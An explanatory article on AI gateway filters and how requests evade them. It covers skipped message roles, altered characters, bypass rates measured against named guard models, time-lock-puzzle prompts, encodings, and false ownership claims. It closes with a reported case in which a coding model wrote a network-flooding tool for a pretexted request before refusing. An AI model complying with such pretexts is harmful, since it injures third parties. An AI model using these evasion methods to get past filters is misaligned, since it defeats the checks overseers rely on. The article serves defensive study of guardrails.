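# Evasion of AI gateway filters and the use of anomaly detection against it

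## What an AI gateway checks

An AI gateway is a service that relays requests from users and applications to AI models, relays the answers back, and applies rules to both. Companies place one between their staff and the models they rent from outside vendors. The gateway's rules, called its policy, cover content (what a request or an answer contains) and access (who may use which model or tool). Evasion is getting a request that the policy should block past the gateway with the request's purpose intact. An adaptive attacker changes each request based on how the gateway treated the previous one. A static policy makes this easier because it stays the same while the attacker adapts. One defense is anomaly detection, which flags traffic that departs from a model of normal traffic, so it needs no prior example of the attack.

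AI gateways grew out of API gateways, which companies already used to relay traffic between programs. Shrinivasan recounts in *From LLM Proxies to Agentic Control Planes* that early AI gateways gave teams a single interface to several model vendors, counted usage and retried failed calls. Later ones also control which tools an AI agent may call, and inspect prompts for confidential data and attacks.

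### The path of one request

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and carries about 200 billion tokens (word fragments) a day to more than 100 models. If an employee typed "How do I reset my e-mail password?" into a company assistant there, the question would pass through the gateway roughly as follows.

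A request to the gateway carries an internal credential, which is a token tied to either the employee or the application, and never a vendor's own key. The gateway authenticates the caller and checks whether they may use the requested model. A caller without permission gets the same "not found" reply as someone who asked for a model that does not exist, which avoids revealing which hidden models exist. The gateway then compares the caller's spending so far that day, week or month with the caps that apply, and can also limit requests per minute.

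Where the data involved call for it, PayPal next checks the content for personal and payment data. It uses fixed patterns and an in-house detection model that takes the surrounding words into account, since the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the use case, the gateway blocks the request, masks the sensitive passage, or replaces it with a realistic substitute and restores the original in the answer. The password question contains no such data, so it goes on unchanged.

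The gateway then translates the request into the format of the vendor hosting the model, attaches that vendor's credential and forwards it. The answer comes back in pieces, which the gateway translates and meters as they pass. PayPal's gateway processes the answer's content only where the data policy requires it, for instance to restore swapped values. Other products check the answer itself. The filter in Kong's *AI Semantic Response Guard Policy*, for example, compares the full answer with lists of allowed and denied responses before the client receives it. Finally, the gateway records who sent the request, which model answered, how many tokens it took and what they cost. It also records blocked requests, which later helps people looking for abuse.

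Every step needs a rule for what happens when it fails. At PayPal, access and data checks fail closed, meaning the gateway blocks the request if a check cannot run. Monitoring fails open, so requests still go through during a monitoring outage.

### Pattern lists

PayPal's check is meant to prevent data leaks. Checks for forbidden subjects use similar methods, the simplest of which is a list of regular expressions, or patterns for matching text. Kong, which makes gateway software, offers this as its prompt guard. According to Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy*, an operator can write a deny list, an allow list or both. The guard blocks any request that matches the deny list, whatever else it contains. If there is an allow list, a request must also match an entry on it to reach the model.

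The sample lists in Kong's *Allow and deny* are meant for an IT helpdesk. They allow phrases such as "what is", "how do I", "install" and "reset", and deny terms such as "hack", "phish", "malware", "exploit" and "dating". Each pattern has the form `(?i).*hack.*`. The opening `(?i)` makes the match ignore capitals, and `.*` stands for any run of characters, so the pattern matches wherever those four letters occur in a row, including inside a longer word. Applying the lists by hand to a few requests gives this:

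| Request | Allow list | Deny list | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I reset my e-mail password? | "how do I", "reset" | no match | reaches the model |
| How do I sign up for the hackathon? | "how do I" | "hack" | blocked |
| How do I reset my password after updating my phone? | "how do I", "reset" | "dating", inside "updating" | blocked |
| How do I report a phishing e-mail? | "how do I" | "phish" | blocked |
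| My laptop will not start. | no match | no match | blocked |
| A "how do I" question about reading a colleague's mail without her knowledge | "how do I" | no match | reaches the model |

The filter blocks four ordinary helpdesk questions, including one from an employee trying to do the right thing about phishing. It lets through the only request the policy's author would have wanted to stop, because that request describes the act in everyday words. Restricting the pattern to the whole word "hack" lets the hackathon question through, but it also lets through "hacking" and "hacker" unless the operator adds them, and the request in the last row still passes. Such repairs have limited effect because the list matches spellings, while the policy's author wanted to block a subject that can be worded in a great many ways.

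Patterns are still useful for targets with a fixed form, such as card numbers or the invisible characters that Kong's documentation recommends blocking. Matching them takes little compute and gives predictable results.

### Similarity to listed examples

A similarity check tries to compare meanings. The operator lists example prompts instead of patterns. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each example into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The gateway does the same to every incoming request and measures the angle between the vectors. For a request with vector $a$ and a listed example with vector $b$, the cosine similarity is

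$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors for two texts point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real vectors contain many more numbers. The configuration in Kong's *Only allow messages about a specific topic* uses 1,024 per text and lists whole topics, such as network troubleshooting, as its allowed examples.

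The operator then sets a threshold $\tau$, and the gateway blocks a request when its similarity to any denied example reaches $\tau$. Some products report distance instead, where lower means closer. In a sample response in Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, a request matches a listed question about picking locks at a distance of 0.12. With cosine distance, which is one minus similarity, that is a similarity of 0.88.

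Lowering the threshold $\tau$ on a deny list catches looser paraphrases but also blocks more harmless prompts. For example, asking how to tell whether someone has been reading your mail is close in subject and vocabulary to asking how to read someone else's. On an allow list, a lower threshold lets more prompts through. No threshold completely separates harmless prompts from harmful ones, because the vector captures a text's subject better than its author's intent. Scores also vary with language, and Kong warns that a prompt in another language can fail to match a denied example that it would match in English.

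### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier, usually much smaller than the model it protects, that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. The boundary between allowed and forbidden comes from the labelled examples its developers train it on, not from the operator's own list. The guard model typically computes a score for each label, often a probability, and a threshold turns the score into a decision, much as in a similarity check.

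Cloudflare, which runs a large content-delivery network, builds such a check into its AI gateway. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the gateway runs Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, on both prompts and answers. The model sorts text into 13 hazard categories, from violent crime to elections, and the operator chooses whether the gateway ignores, flags or blocks text in each category. A separate, much smaller model, with 86 million parameters, checks for prompt injection.

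That separation reflects a difference between two attacks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets a model to do what its developer or operator forbids. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an e-mail awaiting a summary, to turn the model against its user or operator. The user may then be the victim, and the request they typed may be innocent. A gateway that inspects only the user's messages, as Kong's pattern guard does, will miss hostile text in other parts of the request.

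A guard model generalises further than a word list, but it is still a static policy as long as nobody retrains it or changes its threshold. It gives the same text much the same score each time, so an attacker can take their time probing it.

### Error rates and what the attacker can see

Each of these checks has a true positive rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and a false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. In a hypothetical test with 200 attacks and 10,000 legitimate requests, a detector that flags 180 of the attacks and 100 of the legitimate requests has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every request has a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%. Changing the detector's threshold normally raises or lowers both rates together.

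The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that succeed under a study's own definition. It can be lower than the detector's miss rate, because the model behind the gateway may refuse attacks that the detector missed. In the example, 20 of the 200 attacks get past the detector, but if the model refuses 12 of them, 8 succeed, or 4%. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts at each task, each with a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.96^{10}$, about a third. The same defence then has a success rate of 4% counted by attempt and about a third counted by task. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they count the same thing.

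NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups attacks on classifiers, which include guard models, by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST further divides black-box attacks into those that use the classifier's confidence scores and those that get only its final decision, which at a gateway means allow or block. An attacker who sees the scores can tell when a change has brought a request closer to passing even though it is still blocked, which a refusal alone doesn't reveal.

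Operators partly control how much an attacker can learn about their filters. When Kong's prompt guards block a request, they can return a generic error or, in "verbose" mode, the reason. For the pattern guard, the reason includes the pattern that matched, and for the similarity guard, it includes the listed example and the score. Kong recommends verbose mode only for development and trusted internal clients, but this still gives a hostile employee more information than an outsider. Attackers can also study guard models that are published. Cloudflare's documentation names Llama Guard as the model it uses, and Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes that model as open-source, so an attacker can examine a private copy without querying the gateway. The copy doesn't reveal how the operator has configured the gateway, such as which categories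 it blocks.

### Why organisations check in one place, and what it costs

Each application could run these checks itself instead of relying on a gateway. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, in a large company this leaves vendor keys scattered through many teams' code, each integration logging and protecting data in its own way, and security staff with no single place from which to watch. A gateway lets one policy cover many models. At PayPal, a rule can apply to every model with a given tag, including models added later, without being edited. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* adds that the controls run outside an agent's own code, so taking over the agent does not by itself give an attacker control of them. A gateway also provides a single log, which anomaly detection needs to learn what normal traffic looks like.

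The most visible drawback of a gateway is delay. In PayPal's benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, at more than 2,200 requests per second. The benchmark used a simulated vendor and covered authentication, model lookup, credentials and rewriting, but not the content check. Content checks can take far longer. Cloudflare puts the typical delay from Llama Guard at about 500 milliseconds per request, over a hundred times PayPal's median, although the comparison is rough because the systems differ. When several detectors run side by side, the slowest one sets the delay, according to Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. Checking answers is also awkward because users expect text to appear as the model produces it, but a filter that judges the whole answer has to hold it back until the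 end.

A gateway is also a single point of failure, as Microsoft warns in its guide to putting one in front of OpenAI's models. If the gateway fails, everything behind it becomes unreachable. If only the guard model fails, the operator has to either block requests or let them through unchecked. Cloudflare's product blocks the request if any category is set to block, and lets it through unchecked if categories are set only to flag.

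*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that clients cannot tell whether a gateway follows its documented policies, and that a gateway may route their requests to a cheaper model or cut part of a long conversation without telling them.

The gateway also holds credentials for every vendor and sees raw prompts and answers, which makes it a target itself. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including one on a gateway running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source product, and reports intruders harvesting credentials and mining cryptocurrency. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. An intruder who got in that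 way could then run code with full control of the host machine by exploiting LiteLLM's custom code guardrails, which let operators write their own checks.

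## Requests that the filter reads differently from the model

An attacker can get past a gateway without breaking into it, because the filter and the model are separate programs that may work from different versions of the same request. The filter may receive only part of the text, fail to recognise a word with altered letters, or lack the computing time to work out something that the model can. In each case, the filter approves the request because it misses something the model acts on.

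This problem arose in network security long before language models. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examined intrusion detection systems, which watch copies of the data packets crossing a network and raise an alarm when they find a known attack pattern. Such a system might search for the letters "phf", a sign of an attack on a particular web-server program. To find them, it has to put the packets together exactly as the destination computer will.

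A network monitor often can't tell what the destination received. If the monitor accepts a packet that the destination discards, an attacker can use that packet to add letters that only the monitor sees, so that the string "phf" no longer appears in its copy. If the monitor discards a packet that the destination accepts, it misses part of the attack. Some of these mismatches came from simple bugs, such as a monitor that ignored checksums. Others couldn't be fixed within the monitor alone. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and their contents conflicted, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while several Unix systems sometimes kept the newer, so a monitor had to know which system the destination ran to know what it had received. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products of the day, and every class of attack they describe worked against all four.

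An AI gateway has one advantage over those monitors: it relays the traffic instead of watching a copy, so it can hold back or change a request before the model receives it. But a language model is much harder to predict than an operating system, which resolves overlapping fragments by a fixed rule. Nobody has a complete list of the distorted texts that a language model will understand, and models differ. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) ran 270 test cases with instructions written in invisible characters, using two encodings. OpenAI models tended to read one encoding and Anthropic models the other. A gateway like PayPal's, with more than a hundred models behind it, must allow for many such differences.

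### Parts of the request that the filter skips

Kong's pattern guard inspects only the user's messages, and other products have similar limits. A chat request is a list of messages, each with a role, such as "system" for the operator's standing instructions or "user" for what the person typed. Applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, because the model keeps nothing between requests. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard* describes a pattern guard for APISIX, an open-source API gateway, that by default checks only the user role and only the last message. By default, the guard also lets a request through unchecked if it isn't in an AI format that the guard recognises.

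In the documentation's harmless example of the effect, an application asks a model whether a purchase was fairly priced. The guard's allow list requires a dollar amount, and its deny list forbids US phone numbers. A message saying that John paid $12.50 for a coffee in El Paso passes. The same message with a phone number after John's name gets an error. The example then moves the phone number to the system message in one request and to the user message before the last in another. Both requests pass, and the model receives the phone number.

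These defaults make some sense when the operator's own application assembles each request, because the operator wrote the system message and the guard already checked each earlier user message when it was the latest. But a client that calls the gateway directly writes the entire message list, including the roles and the supposed history. Documents and tool results, which can contain prompt injections, can also reach the model outside the last user message.

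Three settings can prevent this evasion. Setting `match_all_roles` to true makes the guard check messages from every role, and `match_all_conversation_history` makes it join all the messages and check the combined text. With both on, the guard rejects the two requests it had let through. Changing `fail_mode` from `skip` to `error` makes it reject requests in formats it doesn't recognise, while `warn` lets them through but logs a warning.

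Each setting has a drawback. If the operator's system message says "Do not discuss malware" and the deny list contains "malware", a guard that checks every role blocks every request. A phone number typed once stays in the history, so the guard also blocks everything the user sends afterwards until the application removes the number. The allow list becomes easier to satisfy, because a price mentioned at the start of the conversation counts for all later messages. Rejecting unknown formats can block ordinary web traffic that takes the same route.

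Rereading the history also takes time. Over a conversation with 20 user messages, a guard that checks the full history at every turn processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages, compared with 20 for a guard that checks only the latest message. The extra time hardly matters for pattern matching, but it can matter for a guard model, which is far slower.

### Altered characters and words

A filter that receives the whole text can still fail to recognise what it contains. Changing one character is enough to break a match in a pattern list. Guard models are more tolerant, but they split text into tokens before classifying it, and a misspelt word or one with a look-alike letter from another alphabet is split into fragments that were rare in the guard's training data. Similarity checks are also vulnerable. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), which presents a guard that uses one, acknowledges that substituted characters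 can push a request's similarity to known attacks below the threshold.

The model behind the filter usually understands altered text better than the filter does. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested large language models on texts full of typing errors, texts with the letters of nearly every word shuffled, and texts with several times more invisible characters than visible ones. Many of the models still performed notably well. A survey of prompt injection, *SoK* (2026), treats this difference as the defining feature of obfuscation, which changes the form of the instruction that the filter checks while preserving its meaning for the model.

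*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on six detectors of prompt injections and jailbreaks. Five were open, downloadable models, with two versions from Protect AI and one model each from Meta, NVIDIA and Vijil. The sixth was Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, a closed service that returns only a verdict. The researchers altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks with twelve techniques that change characters and eight that change words. The word techniques, which came from earlier research on text classifiers, estimate which words most affect the verdict, then replace or misspell them, using the detector's responses to guide the search.

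An attack counted as a success if the detector labelled the altered prompt harmless. The table gives the average success rate against each detector and the share of the original, unaltered attacks that the detector missed.

| Detector | Injections: unaltered | characters changed | words changed | Jailbreaks: unaltered | characters changed | words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 13% |
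| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | – | – | – |
| Meta Prompt Guard | under 1% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 73% | 13% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 13% | 73% | 65% |

The percentages for unaltered injections are based on 650 prompts, from which the team selected the 476, so small differences between those columns mean little. Meta's Prompt Guard caught almost every unaltered injection but missed 70% after character changes, although word changes barely affected it. Protect AI v2 had the opposite weakness. Azure missed 72% after character changes, close to Meta's 70%, but it had already missed 41% of the unaltered injections.

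The second version of Protect AI's filter missed 20% of the injections with changed characters, while the first, released five months earlier, missed 77%. Both versions use the same 184-million-parameter network, so the gain presumably came from training rather than size. Part of the gain was general, since the second version also missed far fewer unaltered injections. Two techniques that hide text in invisible characters still often got past the second version.

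Azure Prompt Shield is closed and reveals no confidence scores, so Hackett and colleagues also tried ranking the words with an open detector, Protect AI v2, and using that ranking to alter prompts sent to Azure. Seven of the eight word techniques did better on injections, by 1 to 10 percentage points. Six did better on jailbreaks, but by only one to three prompts out of 78. The evidence that knowledge of one company's detector helps against another's is therefore fairly good for injections but weak for jailbreaks.

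The model may still refuse a prompt that the detector missed, and the alteration may have ruined the request. In one published example, the software replaced "sensitive" with "specific", which turned a demand for confidential information into a vaguer one. The authors checked that altered prompts still worked, but they say this needs to be measured more rigorously. Four of the five authors work for Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems and so benefits when guardrails look weak, but five of the six detectors are open, so other researchers can repeat most of the tests.

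A later test supports the training-data explanation. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), Protect AI v2 caught all 300 obfuscated prompts in the test set. A new classifier from the same family of networks, trained without obfuscated examples, caught 18%. The new classifier caught every attack in two classes of injection that its training data included, while Protect AI v2 caught about 80%. A guard model's resistance to altered text thus depends heavily on which alterations its developers included in the training data.

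Some alterations still get many harmful requests past most filters. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers, including general-purpose language models instructed to act as filters. For one class of visually altered text, 17 of the 19 systems compared caught less than half of the harmful requests. The other two caught more but also flagged most harmless requests written in the same style. The median general-purpose model caught 10%. Models that can't read such a request well enough to flag it may also be unable to follow it, but *BELLS-O* tested only detection.

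### Normalising the text

The usual defence against altered characters is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the filter checks it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a typical sequence of steps, built for detecting AI-written text, where the same alterations occur. The steps replace look-alike letters with the letters they imitate, turn typographic quotation marks and dashes into plain ones, remove accents, delete invisible formatting characters and reduce repeated spaces to one. This takes little computation. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), which tested systems that answer questions from web documents, Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to the response time.

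Normalisation procedures differ considerably in strength. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines one called NFKC. It converts characters such as full-width Latin letters to ordinary ones, but leaves a Cyrillic letter alone even if it looks exactly like a Latin one, because the two belong to different alphabets. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested NFKC against a look-alike letter attack on a detector of AI-written text. The attack succeeded 41% of the time both with and without NFKC. An operator who switches on standard Unicode normalisation may therefore wrongly believe that it covers look-alikes.

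A carefully chosen table of look-alike characters can close that gap. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text. Deleting invisible characters restored all nine to their original accuracy. A hand-picked table of 47 character pairs brought detection of text with look-alike letters back to between 86% and 104% of its original level, although recovery was much less consistent when the attack had also swapped words. Unicode's far longer list of look-alikes removed 98% of the substituted characters, against 62% for the short table, but it failed to restore detection and led four of the nine detectors to falsely flag more human writing as AI-generated. Gateway filters classify requests by intent rather than authorship, so these rates don't carry over to them, but the result suggests that a longer table isn't necessarily better.

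Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. Without its accent mark, the Spanish word for "year" becomes the word for "anus", which a content filter may well block. Persian and several Indian scripts need invisible joining characters to display words correctly, and many emoji use them to join several symbols. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that take written commands, gives an example involving punctuation, in which an object belongs in "drawer-2". A program that strips punctuation changes this to "drawer2", and the robot may no longer be able to identify the correct drawer.

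The operator also has to decide which version the model should receive. If the gateway forwards the normalised text, the model receives what the filter checked, but users' text may arrive damaged. If it forwards the original, legitimate text stays intact, but the model again receives something different from what the filter checked. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions and raising an alert when normalisation has removed control or formatting characters, since their presence can be a sign of disguise. These alerts still have to account for what is normal in each language, or ordinary Persian will trigger them.

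*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising the training data removes the altered examples a classifier could learn from, so its final version trains on raw text and normalises input only when the classifier is in use.

Normalisation reverses only the changes its author anticipated. It doesn't repair ordinary typing errors, for example. *The Framing Gap* (2026) shows the same limit for a guard that checks outgoing data. The study tested whether attackers could make a tool-using agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o leak a secret. With no guard, 57% of attempts succeeded. A guard that searched for the exact secret reduced this only to 50%, because the agent could encode the secret before sending it. A second guard decoded the encodings its designers had anticipated and stopped every attempt that used them, but 33% of attempts succeeded with an encoding that the researchers had held back for testing.

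A more drastic method avoids that limit by replacing each request with the closest entry on a list of approved commands. In the study of robots, this was the strongest of the text-cleaning defences considered, but the program can pick the wrong command. The method also only suits systems with few tasks, not general-purpose chatbots, which have no such list.

### Filters with less computation than the model

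Better training or a better look-alike table would narrow the gaps described so far, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no improvement to the filter is enough. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

The theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects and has no access to the model's internals. Let $G$ be a source of innocent prompts, varied enough that nobody could list them all. The filter has to let these through, so it can't simply block everything. The theorem states that for any such $G$ there exist a model $M'$ and an attacker's prompt source $G'$, about as fast as $G$, such that prompts from $G'$ can make $M'$ produce harmful output, but no filter that runs significantly faster than $M'$ can tell them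 apart from prompts from $G$.

"Can't tell apart" has a precise meaning in cryptography. Let $F(z)=1$ mean that the filter blocks prompt $z$. Then for every sufficiently fast filter,

$$\Pr[F(z')=1]\approx\Pr[F(z)=1],$$

where $z'$ comes from $G'$ and $z$ from $G$, and the difference is too small to be of use. In terms of error rates, the filter's true positive rate on these attacks equals its false positive rate on innocent prompts. It can block 90% of the attacks only by also blocking about 90% of the innocent requests.

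The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. In the version that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the creator multiplies two secret primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and asks for

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. A solver who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The creator, who knows $p$ and $q$, has a shortcut. They first compute $e=2^t\bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and then $r^e\bmod n$, which gives the same answer.

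A small example has $p=5$, $q=11$, $n=55$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The creator computes $e=1024\bmod 40=24$, then needs five multiplications to get $2^{24}\bmod 55=16$. If $t$ were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the creator's exponent would still be below 40. Anyone can find $p$ and $q$ when the numbers are this small, so a real puzzle uses primes that are far too large to find.

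In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and makes the puzzle look like a string of random digits. A text generator uses random numbers to choose among possible next words, and the attacker gives it the disguised puzzle instead. The generator then produces a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The model $M'$ recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

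The assumption is unproved, as is usual in cryptography, but researchers have built time-lock puzzles from several different hard problems. The more important limit is that this is an existence result. Ball and colleagues construct $M'$ to search its prompts for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them, which no ordinary model does. They concede that this behaviour may look contrived, but argue that an outside filter should work for any model, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They add that contrived-looking weaknesses have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

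That argument refutes any claim that a filter is safe for every model, but it doesn't establish that a particular commercial model has prompts of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by concluding that the result should hold for any filter-based system.

The guarantee also depends on how much less computing power the filter has than the model. According to Ball and colleagues, it usually compares $t$ steps with $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, a puzzle that takes the model a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to a million. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power would fall outside the guarantee, though it might still fail. The paper's conclusion that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted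 to capability is therefore stronger than the theorem proves.

The 2026 version adds experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two small guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma. Unaltered, 34% of the prompts got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma. After the authors encoded the prompts in five simple ways, 66% to 88% got past Llama Guard and 78% to 92% got past ShieldGemma. The authors take this as support for their theory, but it is weak evidence. The theorem is about puzzles that no fast filter could solve, whereas a short program can undo these encodings almost instantly. The guard models could not decode them, but better training or normalisation could fix that. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2026, confirmed that deployed chat services have a weakness of this general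 kind.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, as a normalising gateway does. They prove a similar barrier for these filters, provided that a signal can be hidden in text so that it survives the filter's edits. Their 2025 version includes results against much more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. Such results would concern a company that distrusts its model vendor.

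### Checking the answer and spending more on doubtful requests

A filter that can't decode a request may still detect the harm in the answer, because by then the model has decoded the request. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem that limits filters that check both the prompt and the answer. For any model, there is another model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

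This result covers a narrower kind of case than the result on prompts, though it sounds worse for the defender. The measure of harm represents eventual effects in the world, and computing it may take far longer than running either the model or the filter. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. According to the paper, an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text. This easier case includes a gateway meant to block plainly written instructions for something dangerous.

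Attackers can make detection harder by disguising the request and having the model disguise its answer too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers this way, because one classifier checked only the request and another only the answer. The replacement judges the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is about half the rate, though the estimate is uncertain with only two cases. The new classifier also needed 50% more computation.

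An attacker who uses disguise to get past the filter may also receive a much worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

A gateway can also give the filter more computing power, which can catch many more attacks but add a long delay. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters, running on a single desktop-class machine, caught 25% of 200 injection attacks in a median of 0.31 seconds each. With NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software, which adds model calls, it caught 94.5%, but the median time rose to about 14 seconds.

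More capable filters don't always catch more attacks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general-purpose models beat every specialised filter it tested. In its successor, BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues got more mixed results. On jailbreaks, general-purpose models detected more on three of four test sets and wrongly flagged a median of 14% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, compared with 50% for specialised filters. They also took up to 37 times as long. But on prompt injection, a small dedicated detector caught 92% of attacks, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69%, possibly because the researchers had asked those models to look for harm rather than injection. Within a single developer's range, newer or larger models mostly gave fewer false alarms without catching more attacks.

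Because running a large model on every request is expensive, some developers use a cascade, in which a cheap check screens every request and passes doubtful cases to an expensive one. The cheap check can have many false alarms, because flagging a request only sends it for a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google design with two thresholds. The cheap check's result is final when its score is clearly above or below both thresholds, and a language model decides the cases in between. According to *Exstill* (2026), this sends about 8% of traffic to the language model and gives better results than using that model for everything, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

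A cascade has a weak point because its second, more compute-intensive check never runs on a request that the lighter first check confidently passes. If the first check is an ordinary small filter, the attacks in Ball and colleagues' proof would reach the second check no more often than innocent prompts do.

Google and Anthropic reduce this problem by using a probe as the low-compute check. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. It therefore works from the model's own representation of the request, and it reuses computation the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model.

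In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that judged every exchange in full. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to evade detection over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability.

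The theorem on prompt filters assumes a filter with no access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to probes, which read those internals. Most companies that run a gateway can't build a probe, because they rent their models from outside vendors and receive only text. They have to rely on the vendor for this kind of check or run an open model themselves.

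## Harmful requests in harmless wording

A filter may be unable to decide whether to allow a request even if it understands the request as well as the model does. A system administrator might ask which software versions a company's servers are running to find out what needs updating, and an intruder might ask in exactly the same words to find out what is open to attack. Security specialists call such requests dual-use.

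*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer might ask it, but so might someone who hopes to make a virus that evades antibodies. The harm depends on who is asking and why. A filter can't observe either, and anyone can make up an explanation in the chat.

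If a malicious user and a legitimate user send the same request, a filter that works only from the text must block both or allow both. Its true positive rate on such requests therefore equals its false positive rate. More computation could expose the disguised prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof, but it would not help the filter tell identical requests apart.

### Pretexts in criminals' prompt logs

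Attackers often add a pretext, a false explanation that makes a request look legitimate. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the network company's threat-intelligence group, published a study of pretexts that criminals had used. The study drew on prompt logs, which AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the user's machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the criminals had exposed their logs online by mistake. Talos also recovered instruction files, finished tools and stolen data.

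Talos found no sophisticated encoding in this material. Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

Claims of ownership were among the most common pretexts. One person asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, saying it was for testing the protection on their home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the basic tool. The model began refusing further help only later, around the time large numbers of Android televisions were connecting to the system.

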